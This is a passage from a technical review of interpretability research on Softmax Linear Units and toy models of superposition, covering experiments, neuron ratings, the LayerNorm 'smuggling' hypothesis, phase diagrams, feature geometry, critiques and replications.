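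With the extra LayerNorm, the performance penalty disappeared. Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1 to 64 layers, from 10 million to about 50 billion parameters, each size roughly four times the one before. The SoLU models always performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, and the figure for the largest was 1.01. In most cases the difference in loss was within about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), against total losses of 1.6 to 3 nats. On seven sets of language tasks, neither kind of model was better overall. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and the ordinary ones at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Training slowed by less than 1%. The researchers reused the training settings from their earlier ordinary models without tuning them for SoLU, so the comparison may slightly understate what SoLU models can do.

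Language models with similar scores can have different representations. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compares GeLU and SoLU models by stitching, which means feeding the output of one model's early layers into another model's later layers through a learned linear map. Stitching worked best between two SoLU models, next best between two GeLU models, and worst between mixed pairs, especially when SoLU layers fed into GeLU layers. Tests on downstream tasks hardly revealed these differences. Elhage and colleagues had written that two networks can "perform equivalent computations" while one is much easier for people to read. The stitching results support the more modest claim that the two networks make equally good predictions from representations that a linear map can't fully convert into each other.

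### Rating 660 neurons

Establishing what one neuron does can take months, as it did for the curve detectors. Elhage and colleagues instead measured whether a neuron suggests a plausible interpretation at first glance. The procedure was as follows:

1. Pick 60 neurons at random from an ordinary model and 60 from the SoLU model of the same size.
2. For each neuron, collect passages of text on which it fires strongly, typically 20 passages of a few paragraphs each, and highlight the tokens in shades of red according to the activation.
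3. Shuffle the neurons, so that the evaluator doesn't know which model a neuron comes from.
4. Give the evaluator one to two minutes. If a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase relating to music, explains at least 80% of the strongest firings, the neuron counts as interpretable.

Three of the paper's authors evaluated 660 neurons. Of these, 600 came from models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, and 60 came from a 16-layer control model that had GeLU and the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU.

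In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the evaluators found about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. With 60 neurons in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points. A gap of 25 points at a single model size would be fairly convincing, and the same gap at four sizes is very unlikely to be due to chance. One evaluator found a much larger effect, with about 20% of the ordinary neurons interpretable against 60% of the SoLU neurons, while the other two found about 40% against 60%. This evaluator applied a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore small activations.

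At 64 layers the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, or one standard error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SoLU helped the largest model. Elhage and colleagues suggested that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people don't recognize within two minutes. But then one would expect the ordinary 64-layer model to do worse than the smaller ordinary models too, and its share was about the same as theirs. They also suggested that something about deep models, or about how they train, might weaken the effect of SoLU.

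The control model with LayerNorm alone scored about halfway between its ordinary and SoLU counterparts, which suggests that LayerNorm accounted for about half of the improvement in readability. But the control was only about 12 points from either model, little more than one standard error, so LayerNorm's true contribution could be close to none of the improvement or close to all of it.

Joel Burget posted a summary, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, on the forum LessWrong on July 4, 2022. He wanted to see the experiment repeated with a larger sample. He also noticed that the researchers were less careful in a companion video, where they called the difference between the models "night and day". They knew which model they were looking at when they formed that impression.

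### What the readable neurons did

The researchers also explored the SoLU models informally. One-layer models were the most convenient because their neurons affect only the scores for the next token. They could form a theory about a neuron from the passages that activate it, then check the theory against the tokens it makes more likely. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that appeared to fire only on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits and is common in web addresses. Its weights raised the scores of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lowered the scores of English words. The neuron thus implements an understandable rule that base64 text is likely to be followed by more base64.

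In larger models, the readable neurons in early layers often combined tokens into words. One fired on the token "ing" only when it completed "Trending". Three others fired on the token "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans text, and none fired on the English verb. Before SoLU, the group had made almost no progress on the first MLP layer of any model.

Some neurons in the last layers did the reverse, spelling words out token by token. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, as in "stragglers". In the middle layers, one neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people. Elhage and colleagues also saw neurons that seemed to split as models grew. A small model might have one neuron for hexadecimal (base 16) text, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters such as "3".

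They selected these examples and made no systematic comparison with ordinary models. They also said they were not very confident in most of these interpretations. The interpretation of the base64 neuron is among the better supported, since the neuron's weights are consistent with the passages that activate it.

### How LayerNorm undoes the penalty

Leaving aside its learned scale and shift, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If one multiplies the whole vector by a positive number, the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, and the result doesn't change. The denominator of the softmax, Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), is one positive number that divides every entry of the layer. It therefore cancels:

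LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x · exp(x))

In practice LayerNorm also contains a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so the cancellation is very slightly inexact.

The vector (1, −1, 1, −1) shows what this does to a spread-out feature. (With (1, 1, 1, 1), subtracting the mean would leave only zeros.) The exponentials of its entries are 2.72 and 0.37, which occur twice each and add up to 6.17. The gates are therefore 0.44 and 0.06, and SoLU gives (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), which is less than a third as long as the original. This vector has a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so LayerNorm turns 0.44 into (0.44 − 0.19)/0.25 = 1 and −0.06 into (−0.06 − 0.19)/0.25 = −1. LayerNorm restores the original vector exactly only because the example is so symmetrical. In general, it restores the size of a suppressed vector but not the proportions of its entries.

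If an aligned feature is also present, with 4 on the first neuron, the input becomes (5, −1, 1, −1), and SoLU followed by LayerNorm gives (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58). The aligned feature alone gives (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), so the spread-out feature has almost vanished. Elhage and colleagues proposed that SoLU creates two tiers of features in this way. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active, because LayerNorm then enlarges what SoLU shrank. They wrote that LayerNorm may let the network "smuggle" superposition through in small activations.

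The cancellation also means that the softmax has no effect on the model's predictions when the extra LayerNorm is present. Elhage and colleagues noted that one could train the same model with x · exp(x) as its activation function. The softmax changes only the activations that the researchers examined, which they recorded before the extra LayerNorm. It divides all the neurons' activations for a given token by the same number, so their order stays the same. But that number differs between tokens, so the softmax affects which passages count as a neuron's strongest, and those were the passages that the evaluators judged. Some of the gain in the ratings could therefore come from how the researchers displayed the activations rather than from anything the network learned.

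Elhage and colleagues looked for smuggled features by comparing passages at many levels of activation before and after the LayerNorm. Neurons that had seemed interpretable before the LayerNorm looked less so after it, mostly at low activations. One author then took a closer look at a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this interpretation, and found that far more of the weak activations were unrelated to it after the LayerNorm. The check was informal, and he knew whether each example came from before or after the LayerNorm, but the researchers found the effect so striking that they believed it was real.

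Smuggling would produce this pattern, but harmless noise might too, because LayerNorm enlarges every weak vector, including any entries that later parts of the network ignore. The count shows that unrelated activity becomes more visible after the LayerNorm, but the check didn't test whether the model uses that activity.

### Is the recovery evidence for superposition?

Elhage and colleagues called their results "moderate evidence" for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons. They reasoned that performance fell because SoLU discourages features from sharing neurons, and recovered because the LayerNorm allowed sharing again. If so, the shared features must have been useful, and the network evidently couldn't give each one its own neuron.

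The last step matters because polysemantic neurons alone don't imply superposition. As in the German-and-code example, the features may merely lie along tilted axes. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the SoLU paper, draws this distinction in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, as does *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. If tilted axes were the only cause, a network trained with SoLU could align its features with the neurons and lose little performance. A large and lasting drop in performance would be more likely if there weren't enough neurons. This argument is reasonable as long as the drop came from a shortage of neurons and the recovery came from hidden features.

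Both could have had other causes. LayerNorm often makes networks easier to train, whatever their activation function. Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021), in *NormFormer*, had already added a LayerNorm in the same place, after the GeLU in ordinary transformers, along with two other normalization steps in the attention layers. They were trying to stop the early layers from receiving much larger gradients (the signals that adjust the weights) than the later ones, as happens in a standard transformer. With all three steps, a model with 1.3 billion parameters reached the same quality 24% sooner. Removing only the LayerNorm in the MLP layer raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 15.88 to 16.14.

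That rise corresponds to about 0.016 nats. In the SoLU experiments, a 5% difference in model size corresponded to roughly 0.01 nats, so performing like a model 30–50% smaller raises the loss by very roughly 0.07 to 0.14 nats. If these figures carry over between the two groups' models, the general benefit of LayerNorm would explain between a tenth and a quarter of the recovery. They may not, because the data and the rest of the architecture differed, and Shleifer and colleagues measured the effect with their two other changes in place.

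A more serious rival explanation is that LayerNorm repairs faults peculiar to SoLU. One is that SoLU's outputs are tiny in a wide layer. Another is that aligned features weaken each other. If ten features are equally active on ten separate neurons, SoLU gives each about a tenth of the strength it would have alone. LayerNorm raises this to nearly a third, because it divides by a standard deviation that grows only with the square root of the number of active neurons. A network without any superposition would also benefit from both repairs, so it too would perform worse with SoLU and recover with LayerNorm.

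The control model doesn't settle this. Elhage and colleagues trained it to measure how much of the improvement in readability came from LayerNorm, and used it for the ratings. Judging the argument about superposition would require knowing how much the extra LayerNorm lowers the loss of a GeLU model. A large improvement would favor the simple explanation that LayerNorm helps any network. It would also mean that SoLU still hurt performance, and that the comparison with ordinary models hid this because they lacked the extra LayerNorm. A small improvement would rule out the simple explanation, but LayerNorm might still be fixing problems specific to SoLU. To test for that, one could replace the LayerNorm with a fixed, learned multiplier, which would correct the overall scale of the outputs but couldn't enlarge the suppressed vectors more than the others.

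In January 2023, Nanda's *200 COP in MI* ("concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability") listed the smuggling idea as a speculation that still needed testing. He suggested checking how much LayerNorm's scaling varies between tokens. He also suggested looking for neurons with a low activation before the LayerNorm but a large effect on the prediction, and for tokens where the MLP layer has a large effect though no single neuron does.

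Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, tried all three on a one-layer SoLU model during a hackathon. The scaling grew with the length of ordinary sentences and of a prompt that repeated the word "ice", but for strings of random words it shrank again beyond about 25 tokens. They then deleted the weakest 10% of activations after the LayerNorm and measured the change in the loss. They found no distinct group of weak activations with a large effect on the loss. LayerNorm also did not enlarge activations more at positions where the layer mattered and no neuron stood out than it did elsewhere.

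Bagiński and colleagues found no compelling evidence for smuggling and left the question open. They had worked quickly, with a small set of prompts and without careful checking. A one-layer model may also be poorly suited to detecting smuggling, since the paper reports that SoLU without LayerNorm hurt performance more in larger models.

Superposition predicts this recovery, but so do other explanations, and the experiments did little to distinguish between them. Elhage and colleagues described the evidence as circumstantial in their discussion. They later added a note that *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, supersedes the paper's account of the hypothesis.

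### What the ratings could not see

Burget admired the design of SoLU but was surprised that it still worked after the researchers had "half" let superposition back in. He asked which features get their own neurons, and said he would trust the method more if they were the most common and important ones. The paper's evidence doesn't answer his question, because the evaluators judged whether a neuron was readable, not how much the model depended on it.

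The sharpest criticism came from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who commented on Burget's post, calling the result "extremely concerning for safety". Gwern worried that such methods might produce a network that looks simple but whose real computation is hidden. Gwern cited CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another and learned to conceal information in its output. Gwern extended the argument to the whole field, saying that researchers keep the methods that produce readable models with little loss of performance, and that some of these methods may pass only because the tests are too weak to find what remains unreadable.

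The SoLU models were trained to predict text, with no reward for looking readable. If features ended up in small activations, it was because that helped the models predict text well. Gwern's point about selection applies more directly, because the researchers compared architectures by a rating based only on strong activations. Elhage and colleagues saw part of this danger, warning that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss the hidden features and gain a "false sense" of understanding everything. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many more features than before.

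They later became more pessimistic about the rating. In a note added to the paper, they say they had hoped that neurons with a single meaning at strong activations would usually have one at weaker activations too. Further experiments made this seem less likely, at least once researchers start optimizing for readable strong activations. SoLU comes close to doing that by design, since it enlarges the gap between strong and weak activations. They conclude that the rating is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models. They don't withdraw the count of 35% against 60%, but it shows only that more neurons had a recognizable main meaning, and the number with only one meaning remained unknown. In their 2023 work on the problem, the group examined examples from the whole range of a neuron's activation.

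Recent surveys tend to state the SoLU paper's findings more firmly than the evidence allows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the smuggling as something that SoLU revealed. It concludes that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress features, and uses this to motivate constraints on the whole network. The conclusion is plausible, but the most direct evidence in the SoLU paper was one author's unblinded count for one neuron. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes SoLU transformers as uncommon and the method as unable to explain complex neurons in later layers. But Elhage and colleagues found readable neurons in the last layers of their models, and the weakness they reported was a smaller benefit in their largest model.

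## The toy model of September 2022: storing more features than dimensions

The SoLU experiments could not settle whether language models use superposition, partly because nobody had a list of the features in those models. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, published on September 14, 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by generating artificial data with features they chose. They trained very small networks to pass this data through fewer dimensions than it had features, then checked which features the networks could still reproduce.

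### The model and what it stands for

An input is a vector x with n entries, one for each feature. Each entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The density p = 1 − S is the chance that a feature is active. The network compresses x into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

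x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has one column for each feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. Training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

which adds up the squared errors over all inputs and features. The importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i costs.

The vector x stands for the activations of an imagined larger network with a neuron for every feature, and h stands for a layer of the smaller network that researchers observe. The data reflect three assumptions about real features: most are absent from most inputs, there are far more of them than neurons, and some matter more than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a classifier that distinguishes many dog breeds. Most of the experiments also treat features as independent, though real features often aren't. Elhage and colleagues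 describe the uniform distribution of feature strengths as an arbitrary choice.

The model uses the same matrix to compress and rebuild its input. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a blog post about the paper, explains that this is reasonable because Wᵀ would undo W perfectly if the columns of W were exactly orthogonal and of length 1, so it should work fairly well when they are nearly orthogonal. A positive bias can output the average value of a feature that the network doesn't store, and a negative bias can cancel small false signals for a feature that it does store.

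The hidden layer has no activation function and therefore no privileged basis. The paper uses this model to study how many features fit into a layer, and uses other models with a nonlinearity in the hidden layer to study whether features line up with neurons.

Since the features are known, the weights show which ones the network stores. The network stores feature i if Wᵢ has a length near 1, and doesn't if the length is near 0. The matrix WᵀW has the squared lengths on its diagonal and the overlaps between features everywhere else. In a revision of the paper, Elhage and colleagues added that sparse features in superposition are the "ground truth" of these models, not merely a useful interpretation. The claim is fair for these models because the researchers put the features in by hand.

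### Twenty features in five dimensions

The first experiment used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions. Importance fell by 30% from each feature to the next, so the last feature was roughly 1/900 as important as the first. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU.

The linear model stored the five most important features at right angles to one another and ignored the other fifteen, however sparse the data were. The ReLU model did the same with fully dense data, but stored more than five features as the data became sparser. At first, the additional features came in opposed pairs, in which one feature's vector is the negative of the other's. These pairs formed among the less important features, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, all the stored features shared dimensions, and many biases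 became negative. A larger model with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

With five features in two dimensions, the solutions can be drawn on paper. When the data is dense, the model represents the two most important features at right angles and does not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two opposed pairs and leaves out the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it represents all five, which point to the corners of a pentagon.

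These experiments showed that a ReLU and sparse data can be enough for ordinary training to make a network store more features than it has dimensions. If training could not do this, the superposition hypothesis could have been dismissed. The experiments don't show that language models store features this way.

### Feature benefit and interference

The difference between the two models comes from how they handle overlaps. Adapting earlier work on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues write the linear model's loss, apart from constant factors, as

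L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features i and j. They call the first term feature benefit. It shrinks to zero as the network stores each feature at full length. The second term is interference, which grows when stored features are not at right angles.

In the linear model, superposition never lowers the loss below what is possible without it. If all importances are 1, the two terms together equal the squared distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which would reproduce every input perfectly. But WᵀW passes everything through m dimensions, so its rank is at most m and its squared distance from the identity is at least n − m. Storing m features at right angles and dropping the rest already achieves n − m, so no other arrangement can do better. When importances differ, the best solution is to keep the m most important features.

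With a ReLU, the loss depends on how many features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues split it into the loss on inputs with no active feature, with one, with two, and so on. When features are sparse, the first few terms matter most. For example, with 20 features and a density of 0.01, about 82% of inputs are empty, 17% contain one active feature and only 2% contain more. Empty inputs merely penalize positive biases. For inputs with one feature active at full strength, the loss is

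L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

The terms have the same meaning as before, but the interference term now includes the ReLU. If feature i is active and Wⱼ points partly in the opposite direction to Wᵢ, their dot product is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, and the model correctly represents feature j as absent. Negative interference therefore adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active. Positive interference does add to the loss, but a negative bias can push a small false signal below zero. The bias also weakens the feature's own signal, and trained networks compensated with slightly longer vectors.

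### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off is easiest to calculate with two features and one hidden dimension. W is then a pair of numbers. The model here has no bias, and the features have importances 1 and I, where I is at most 1.

One option is W = [1, 0], which stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second, so the error on the second feature is the feature itself. That feature is active with probability p, and the average square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the expected loss is Ip/3.

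The other option is the opposed pair W = [1, −1], which gives h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and the correct output, (0.8, 0). Without the ReLU, the output would be (0.8, −0.8). The input (0.8, 0.3) gives h = 0.5 and the output (0.5, 0), so both features are off by 0.3, the smaller of the two strengths. In general, the pair makes no error unless both features are active, and then each is off by the smaller strength. Both are active with probability p², and the average square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is 1/6, so the expected loss is p²(1 + I)/6.

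Sharing is cheaper than dropping if p²(1 + I)/6 < Ip/3, which simplifies to

p < 2I/(1 + I).

If the second feature is half as important as the first, sharing a dimension gives a lower loss than dropping the second feature when the density p is below 2/3. If it is a tenth as important, p must be below about 0.18. The loss from dropping a feature is proportional to p and the loss from sharing is proportional to p², so sharing is always better once the features are sparse enough, but they must be sparser when one matters much less than the other.

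Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by training models with one feature of importance 1 and an "extra" feature whose importance ranged from 0.1 to 10, at densities from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten models at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They also calculated a second map by finding which of the weights [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1] gave the lowest loss at each point. Both maps have a region where the extra feature is not represented, one where it shares the dimension and one where it occupies the dimension alone.

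"Toy Models of Superposition" calls the boundaries phase changes, in the loose sense of a sudden jump. In the calculated map, the losses of two arrangements cross at the boundary. The lowest loss is continuous there, but its slope changes abruptly, and the best weights switch directly from one arrangement to the other.

### McGrath's "confused feature" solution

In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind derived the exact expected loss for every W in this two-feature model without a bias, not just for the three candidates. When density was high and both features were important, the loss was lowest near W = (1/√2, 1/√2), which was not one of the three. There, the two features have the same direction instead of opposite ones. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

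With these weights, both outputs equal the average of the two inputs. The input (0.8, 0.3) gives (0.55, 0.55), so each feature is off by 0.25, a little less than with the opposed pair. The input (0.8, 0) gives (0.4, 0.4), which is much worse. At I = 1, each feature is always off by half the difference between the two, so the cost is half the average of (x₁ − x₂)². That average is 2(p/3 − p²/4), and the cost is

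p/3 − p²/4.

When I = 1, the opposed pair has a loss of p²/3. The confused solution's loss, p/3 − p²/4, is lower if p > 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Density p | Dropping one feature, [1, 0] | Opposed pair, [1, −1] | Confused, (1/√2, 1/√2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

The calculated phase diagram therefore compared only a short list of candidate solutions. Without a bias, none of them is the best solution when features are dense and equally important. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realized such a solution was possible without correlated features.

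The bias makes a large difference here, though. If the network outputs the average value p/2 for a dropped feature, dropping costs only I(p/3 − p²/4). At I = 1 that equals the cost of the confused solution, and for smaller I it is lower. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained for their diagram had biases, so McGrath's solution doesn't refute what they measured. It does remove the impression that the second feature has only three possible fates. With the dropped feature's bias included, an opposed pair without biases wins below p = 4/7 at equal importance, instead of at any density below 1. (Adding biases to the pair would lower its cost a little and move the boundary again.)

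McGrath also found that not every boundary is sharp. In one part of the diagram, the best weights move smoothly from one arrangement to the other as sparsity changes, which explains a blurry area where the three regions meet. Elsewhere the loss has two minima, and training can easily end in the worse one because more starting points lead to it. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), therefore distinguishes calculations of the best solution from phase diagrams, which show the solutions that training reached.

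The paper contains a second diagram, for three features in two dimensions. Its calculated version compares four candidates: dropping the extra feature, dropping one of the others, pairing the extra feature with one of the others, and pairing the other two. It leaves out the triangle, in which all three features share the plane evenly. This omission probably matters little, because for three equally important and very sparse features, the triangle has a loss of about 3p²/8, slightly more than the p²/3 for an opposed pair with the third feature on its own dimension.

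### Triangles and pentagons

To study larger arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. A stored feature has a squared length of about 1, so the sum of all squared lengths, ‖W‖²_F, is roughly the number of stored features. They plotted 30 divided by this sum, the number of dimensions per stored feature. They expected the curve to decline smoothly as sparsity grew, but it had flat stretches at 1 and 1/2. At 1/2, the models stored about 60 features in 30 opposed pairs over a wide range of sparsity.

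Geometry helps explain the flat stretch. In m dimensions, at most 2m nonzero vectors can have pairwise dot products that are all zero or negative, and m mutually perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors reach this limit. The network can therefore represent up to 2m features without positive interference. Any further feature introduces some, which adds to the loss even when only one feature is active, so representing more than 2m becomes worthwhile only when features are much sparser.

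The average conceals more structure, which they measured with the dimensionality of a single feature:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator is about 1 for a stored feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. For vectors of length 1, each term of the sum is the squared cosine of an angle:

- In an opposed pair, the cosines are 1 and −1, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
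- In a triangle, the other two features are at 120 degrees, with cosines of −1/2. The sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, so D = 2/3.
- In a pentagon, two features are at 72 degrees (cosine 0.309) and two at 144 degrees (cosine −0.809). The sum is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so D = 2/5.

The values for individual features clustered at these three fractions and at 3/4, 3/8 and 0. A value of 3/4 corresponds to a tetrahedron, which has four features in three dimensions. A value of 3/8 corresponds to a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees), which has eight features in three dimensions. Features that the model didn't store had a value of 0.

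Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to find how a given number of equal electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere. The two problems are similar because, when a fixed number of features have length 1 and the biases are zero, the feature benefit in L₁ is constant, so reducing the loss means spreading points over a sphere to minimize their interference.

In the 30-dimensional space, the features formed small shapes at right angles to each other rather than one large shape. The solution to the Thomson problem for five points on an ordinary sphere is a triangle with one point above it and one below. In the toy model, this shape appears as three features with D = 2/3 and two with D = 1/2, because the triangle and the opposed pair occupy separate dimensions and don't interfere. Small groups also limit how many false signals can add up on one feature.

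In these examples, the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions, m, since 3 × 2/3 = 2 and 5 × 2/5 = 2. Elhage and colleagues had noticed this but had no proof. Fred Zhang, a PhD student at Berkeley, explained it in a later comment using the leverage score, a quantity from numerical linear algebra that measures how much one row contributes to a matrix. Leverage scores always sum to the matrix's rank, which is at most m. Dᵢ is never larger than the leverage score, so the dimensionalities can't add up to more than m. The two are equal when the features are spread evenly over all directions.

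Different arrangements can have the same dimensionality. In McGrath's confused solution, each feature has D = 1/2, as in an opposed pair, but the network can't distinguish the two features. The shapes also depend on the training conditions. In a follow-up comment, Tom Henighan and Olah reported cleaner shapes when more features had to fit in the available space, especially at high sparsity, and when training ran longer.

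### Unequal and correlated features

Features in real networks are unlikely to be equally common or independent. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of unequal frequency with five features in two dimensions. The features formed a pentagon when each had a density of 0.05, and the researchers then varied the density of one. When they made it more common, the other four moved away from it and the pentagon stretched. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposed pairs. The losses of the two arrangements cross at that point. Training often settled on the arrangement with the higher loss, so they trained each model several times and kept the result with the lowest loss.

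"Toy Models of Superposition" then linked features in groups. Features in a correlated group were always active or inactive together, though their strengths varied independently. In an anticorrelated group, only one feature could be active at a time. With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the features of each pair ended up at right angles, which avoids interference between features that occur together. Anticorrelated features ended up opposite each other, where interference does no harm because they are never both active.

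With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, there was no room for right angles, so the members of each pair ended up side by side in a hexagon. Below a density of about 0.05, all six features remained distinct. As density rose, the pairs merged one after another, each into a single direction that represented the sum of its two features, and by about 0.25 all three had merged. Above about 0.5, the solution was that of principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps the directions along which data vary most.

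A larger model had two groups of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Within each group, the features were almost orthogonal, though the model had twice as many features as dimensions. If real networks did the same, researchers could study a narrow kind of text with simple tools such as PCA, as if there were no superposition. Elhage and colleagues warned that such studies would not support claims about a model's behavior on all inputs, which they wanted to be able to make for safety.

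Interference also made the toy models easier to attack. Without superposition, the output for a feature depends only on that feature, but superposition lets many other features affect it slightly, so an adversary can combine small changes to all of them. Elhage and colleagues let an attacker change the input by up to 10% of its average length. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that superposition explains adversarial examples in real networks, because there are other good explanations.

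### What they expected to generalize

Elhage and colleagues described the geometry as in some ways "too elegant to be true" and thought at least part of it was probably specific to their model. They expected real networks to show superposition and a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and perhaps also the link to adversarial examples. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes and how these develop during training.

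The researchers cited two observations as evidence that the toy models resemble real networks. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, whose features are presumably rarer. In language models, neurons in the first MLP layer, which may distinguish very specific uses of a word, are often extremely polysemantic. Both observations fit the prediction that sparser features share neurons more. But nobody had measured the sparsity of those features, and the researchers knew of the observations before they built the toy models, so this was not a strong test.

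### Replications

Several researchers repeated the experiments before or soon after publication. Most had seen preliminary results, and Elhage and colleagues had invited their comments, but those who worked before publication wrote their own code from the description in an early draft. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reproduced all the plots for the basic results and the phase diagrams, and one of the geometry plots. McGrath reproduced the basic results and the phase diagrams. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clustering of dimensionalities and the sudden jumps during training "with very little fuss". Spencer Becker-Kahn, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student in Tübingen, each repeated parts of the work and found nothing that contradicted the original results.

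A bug in the original code is therefore very unlikely to explain the results. However, Sachan reported that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, so the point where features start sharing dimensions is a property of the ReLU model, not of superposition in general.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the experiment with different numbers of features per dimension. With one feature per dimension, every feature got its own dimension at all seven levels of sparsity. With two, 74% of features shared dimensions at a sparsity of 0.3. With four or eight, features began sharing dimensions at a higher sparsity, near 0.6.

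In one result, with 160 features in 20 dimensions and a sparsity of 0.99, every feature had a dimensionality of about 0.08. The study's rule would have classed them all as missing, yet the network reproduced its inputs well. Each feature overlapped slightly with many others, in no recognizable shape. The dimensionalities add up to only about 13 of the 20 dimensions, so this isn't the even packing that Zhang described. A low dimensionality can mean either that a feature is missing or that it shares dimensions with many others, and the length of its vector shows which.

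### Later theory of the same model

During training, Elhage and colleagues saw features jump from one dimensionality to another as the loss suddenly dropped. McGrath suggested that the network might be moving between separate minima. Chen, Lau and colleagues analyzed the jumps in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

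They derived an exact formula for the loss in the limit of extreme sparsity, where every input has exactly one active feature. For two hidden dimensions, they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient is zero and training can slow down. With six features in two dimensions, a pentagon that ignores the sixth feature has a loss of 0.0687. Most of this comes from the ignored feature, which is active in one input out of six and contributes 1/18, or 0.0556. Setting the bias for that feature to the feature's average value, 1/12, lowers the loss to 0.0618. A hexagon representing all six features has a loss of 0.0482.

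The hexagon has the lower loss but is also more complex, by a measure called the local learning coefficient. This is 8.5 for the hexagon and 7 for the plain pentagon, which leaves the sixth feature's two weights and its bias largely free. In Bayesian statistics, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they explain the data, the preferred arrangement is approximately the one with the smallest value of

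N × loss + λ log N,

where N is the number of training examples and λ the learning coefficient. With few examples the simpler pentagon can win, but as N grows, the first term outweighs the second and the hexagon takes over. Chen and colleagues confirmed such a switch by experiment. They also found that ordinary training moves through the same polygons, with each drop in the loss accompanied by a rise in estimated complexity. They proposed that every jump in training has a Bayesian transition behind it, but offered this as a hypothesis.

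The hexagon that Chen and colleagues described also qualifies a remark in the 2022 paper that models don't arrange six independent features in this way. In the limit they studied, two features never occur together, so errors on inputs with several active features never add to the loss.

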